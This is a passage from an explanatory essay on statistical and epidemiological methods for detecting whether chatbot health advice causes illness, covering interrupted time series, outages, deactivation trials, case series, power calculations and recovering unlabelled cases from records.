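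Outsiders may also struggle to find out when people used a chatbot. Some buy estimates of web traffic, but *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) shows that these can hide sudden changes. Google's website had a global disruption on 1 May 2024 and Bing had an outage lasting several hours on 23 May, but neither event was visible in that day's estimates of the visitors they sent to other sites. Companies that produce such estimates may smooth them, which suits marketing but removes the sudden changes researchers need.

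### Using the dates when a chatbot changed

Investigators may know when a chatbot changed even if they don't know who used it. They can then use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend past that date and compares the projection with what happened. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on antidepressant prescribing* did this for England, using 26 months of pre-pandemic prescriptions and allowing for seasonal changes.

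Suppose a country had 1,000 poisonings in one month and the number rose by five each month. After two years, the trend predicts 1,120. If a company releases a new model and there are 1,160 poisonings that month, the excess is 40. Comparing the 1,160 with the average of the previous two years, about 1,060, would wrongly attribute 100 poisonings to the model. The method can detect both a sudden step and a change in the slope of the trend.

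Something else may have changed at the same time, such as how people record cases. In 2013 North Dakota stopped requiring reports of road crashes in which nobody was hurt. Recorded collisions with wildlife fell from 3,488 a year to 133, presumably because people no longer reported most of them.

A comparison group can help. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, a study from the Australian state of Victoria, included people whom the new policy didn't affect. A new chatbot model usually reaches most countries within days, so there may be no unaffected group. Researchers could compare heavy and light users, but the two groups differ in age and many other ways.

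Researchers can also test the method on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that the change in requests for help after ChatGPT's launch was within the range seen at placebo dates. The study also found a change in 2024 and 2025 but did not attribute it to ChatGPT, partly because search engines had begun to summarise answers and show Reddit threads more prominently.

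Several events have given researchers dates to work with:

- In 2023 Italians temporarily lost access to ChatGPT after a regulator intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that programmers attached to organisations became less likely to release software in the first two business days. Some people evaded the block, and *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that this dilutes the measured effect. If the block changed behaviour by 10% among those who obeyed it and 30% got round it, researchers would measure 7%.
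- OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT on that Reddit forum began to rise shortly afterwards.
- In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the next 48 hours and found language of attachment in 78.4% of the Japanese ones and 38.2% of the English ones. But OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users and kept it available to software developers until February 2026, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts, so the model had no single withdrawal date.

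None of these studies measured illness. AI outages allow cleaner comparisons because they start without warning and end within hours. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used them to study learning, and Singapore Management University describes a study in which stock trading fell by about 10% while ChatGPT was down. No one appears to have used outages to study health. Researchers might detect an effect on emergency department visits that same night, but they couldn't detect the effect of a diet that takes three months to poison someone.

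### Studies of people with and without AI

Some recent studies measure health or behaviour more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their emotional state did not change significantly.

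This study is a good test of removing AI, but it provides little evidence about wrong advice. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and the effect may come from their asking friends and colleagues for help, which 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned. The result also applies only to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Without a randomised experiment, it is hard to tell whether AI makes people ill or ill people use more AI. A survey described by Harvard Kennedy School linked daily AI use with symptoms of depression. The same team then analysed later symptoms in a way designed to imitate a randomised trial, and found no association (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*). They could not rule out harm to vulnerable people, and an average over all adults could easily hide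 severe harm to a few.

### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the illness and compares how often it occurred in different periods of their lives. Suppose 200 people had strokes during a year in which each asked a chatbot about blood pressure once. Thirty had their stroke in the 30 days after asking, and 170 had it in the other 335 days. The group therefore had one stroke a day in the 30 days after asking and about 0.51 a day otherwise, a ratio of 2.0. At the lower rate, the group would have had about 15 strokes in those 30 days, so the excess is about 15.

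Each person's genes, sex and long-term habits are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference between the two. The investigator needs the date of each question but not the answer. Users who consent could supply the dates from their accounts. The British rofecoxib study used a related method, the case-crossover design, which compares each patient's exposure just before the illness with their exposure earlier.

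The main problem is that people often ask about their health because they already feel ill. A warning symptom could prompt the question, and a stroke could follow a week later whatever the chatbot answered. Comparing people who got wrong answers with people who got right ones would help, but that requires the missing logs. The method is also less reliable if the illness changes later chatbot use, since someone who has had a severe stroke may stop using chatbots.

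### How many extra cases would be noticeable

Suppose a country normally has 100,000 strokes a year and investigators know that baseline exactly. The yearly count still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √100,000, or 316. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the result will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the true excess has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

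2.8 × 316 = 885

Wrong advice would have to cause about 900 extra strokes for investigators to have a good chance of detecting them. If it caused 400, the chance would be only about one in four.

Real baselines are much less certain. If s is the standard deviation of the error in the forecast, the excess needed is about

2.8 × √(100,000 + s²)

| Typical error in the baseline | Extra cases needed for 80% power |
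|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| 1% | 2,900 |
| 2% | 5,700 |
| 5% | 14,000 |

Errors of this size are quite plausible. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that the US suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, before today's chatbots existed. That is about 1.8% a year, which would add 1,800 cases to a baseline of 100,000 in one year, twice the 900. Researchers can adjust for a steady trend, but they can't know that it would have continued at the same rate without the AI advice.

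Counts can also vary more than chance predicts. *Mental Health Care Utilization and Prescription Rates*, a French study of young people, used a statistical model that allows for this. If the variance is four times what chance predicts, the 900 becomes about 1,800.

Rofecoxib's effect was large by this standard. The published estimate averages about 16,000 to 26,000 excess cases a year over the little more than five years the drug was on the market. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) reported an association between such drugs and heart attacks, using population surveillance. But even with individual prescription records, the British study found a statistically significant link only after rofecoxib had been on sale for three years.

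Extra cases of a rare injury are far easier to detect than extra cases of a common one. If a country normally has two cases of bromide poisoning a year, about six more would give investigators an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Hospitals would have to recognise the poisoning, and investigators would have to rule out other explanations, such as a popular video or a mislabelled supplement. Most bad advice, however, leads to common illnesses such as strokes and infections, where extra cases are harder to detect.

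### Finding unlabelled cases in existing records

Some cases may already be in a database without the label that would identify them. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) tried to find unlabelled wildlife collisions among 4.9 million road crashes in Colorado, Utah, Iowa and Illinois. The animal's involvement is often missing from crash records, but these collisions typically involve a single vehicle leaving a dark road, away from junctions and outside busy hours.

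The method has three main steps:

1. Remove any entry that gives away the answer, such as "animal" as the first thing hit. In Iowa, the code 77 in the weather field also gave it away, because police used a shorter form for animal crashes and left the ordinary fields blank.
2. Train a model on labelled crashes to give each record a probability of being a wildlife collision.
3. Use the probabilities to estimate the true share of wildlife collisions, and subtract the share recorded.

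One way to do the last step is to count the records above a cutoff and correct for the model's mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as for a fallible grader. The other way starts with the average of all the records' probabilities, adjusts each probability to fit that overall share, takes a new average, and repeats until the average stops changing. This second method works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 20% of the crashes given a probability of 20% should have involved an animal.

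To test the method, the researchers hid half of Colorado's wildlife labels. The hidden collisions made up 1.91% of all crashes, and the method estimated 1.89%. When three-quarters of the labels were hidden, the true figure was 2.86% and the method estimated 2.84%. In a separate test, a model trained with half the labels hidden still flagged 86% of the hidden collisions.

These results are impressive but probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The estimates of the total appear to come from a model trained on the complete labels. A model trained only on the incomplete ones would tend to reproduce the recorded share and miss the undercount, so an agency needs some records with labels it can trust. The test also assumes that the missing cases resemble the labelled ones. If police mostly fail to record collisions with small animals in towns, the model will have too few examples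 to recognize them.

A model trained on data from other places can give badly wrong estimates. When the researchers trained on three states and estimated the fourth, they got close for Colorado and Utah, but they estimated Iowa's 14% as 1% to 3% and Illinois's 5.3% as almost zero.

For chatbots, a few hospitals could ask every patient about AI advice and use the answers to train a model for other hospitals. Existing reviews might supply some labelled cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched an American medical centre's records for psychosis linked to AI. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost. Both reviews depend on what staff wrote down, so patients who never mentioned a chatbot may differ from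 the labelled cases.

A larger obstacle is that many of these cases may have no distinctive pattern. A stroke after bad advice looks the same on a scan as any other stroke. The method may work for unusual poisonings or delusions, but no model can identify cases whose records look like all the others.

### Whether the advice injured a particular person

A population excess doesn't identify the people harmed. If a drug has a relative risk of 5, the share of heart attacks among its users that are excess cases is

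(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

If people who take a drug have heart attacks at five times the expected rate, 80 of every 100 heart attacks among them are excess cases, but usually nobody can tell which 80. The excess share is 50% at a relative risk of 2 and about 15% at 1.18. Some American courts have treated a relative risk above 2 as evidence that a drug more likely than not caused a patient's illness.

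That share can understate the chance that the drug played a part in a given case. If the drug causes a heart attack two years earlier than it would otherwise have happened, the patient loses two years of health, but a count over the whole period shows no extra heart attack. The share is also too low if the drug protects some patients while harming others, because the relative risk reflects only the net effect.

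To decide whether AI advice harmed a particular person, investigators need evidence about that person, such as what the chatbot said, what the person did next, how soon the illness followed and what else could have caused it. The messages in the Winters case could help a court establish the first two, even if health statistics never show an excess of blood clots among ChatGPT users. A clear national excess wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused his.
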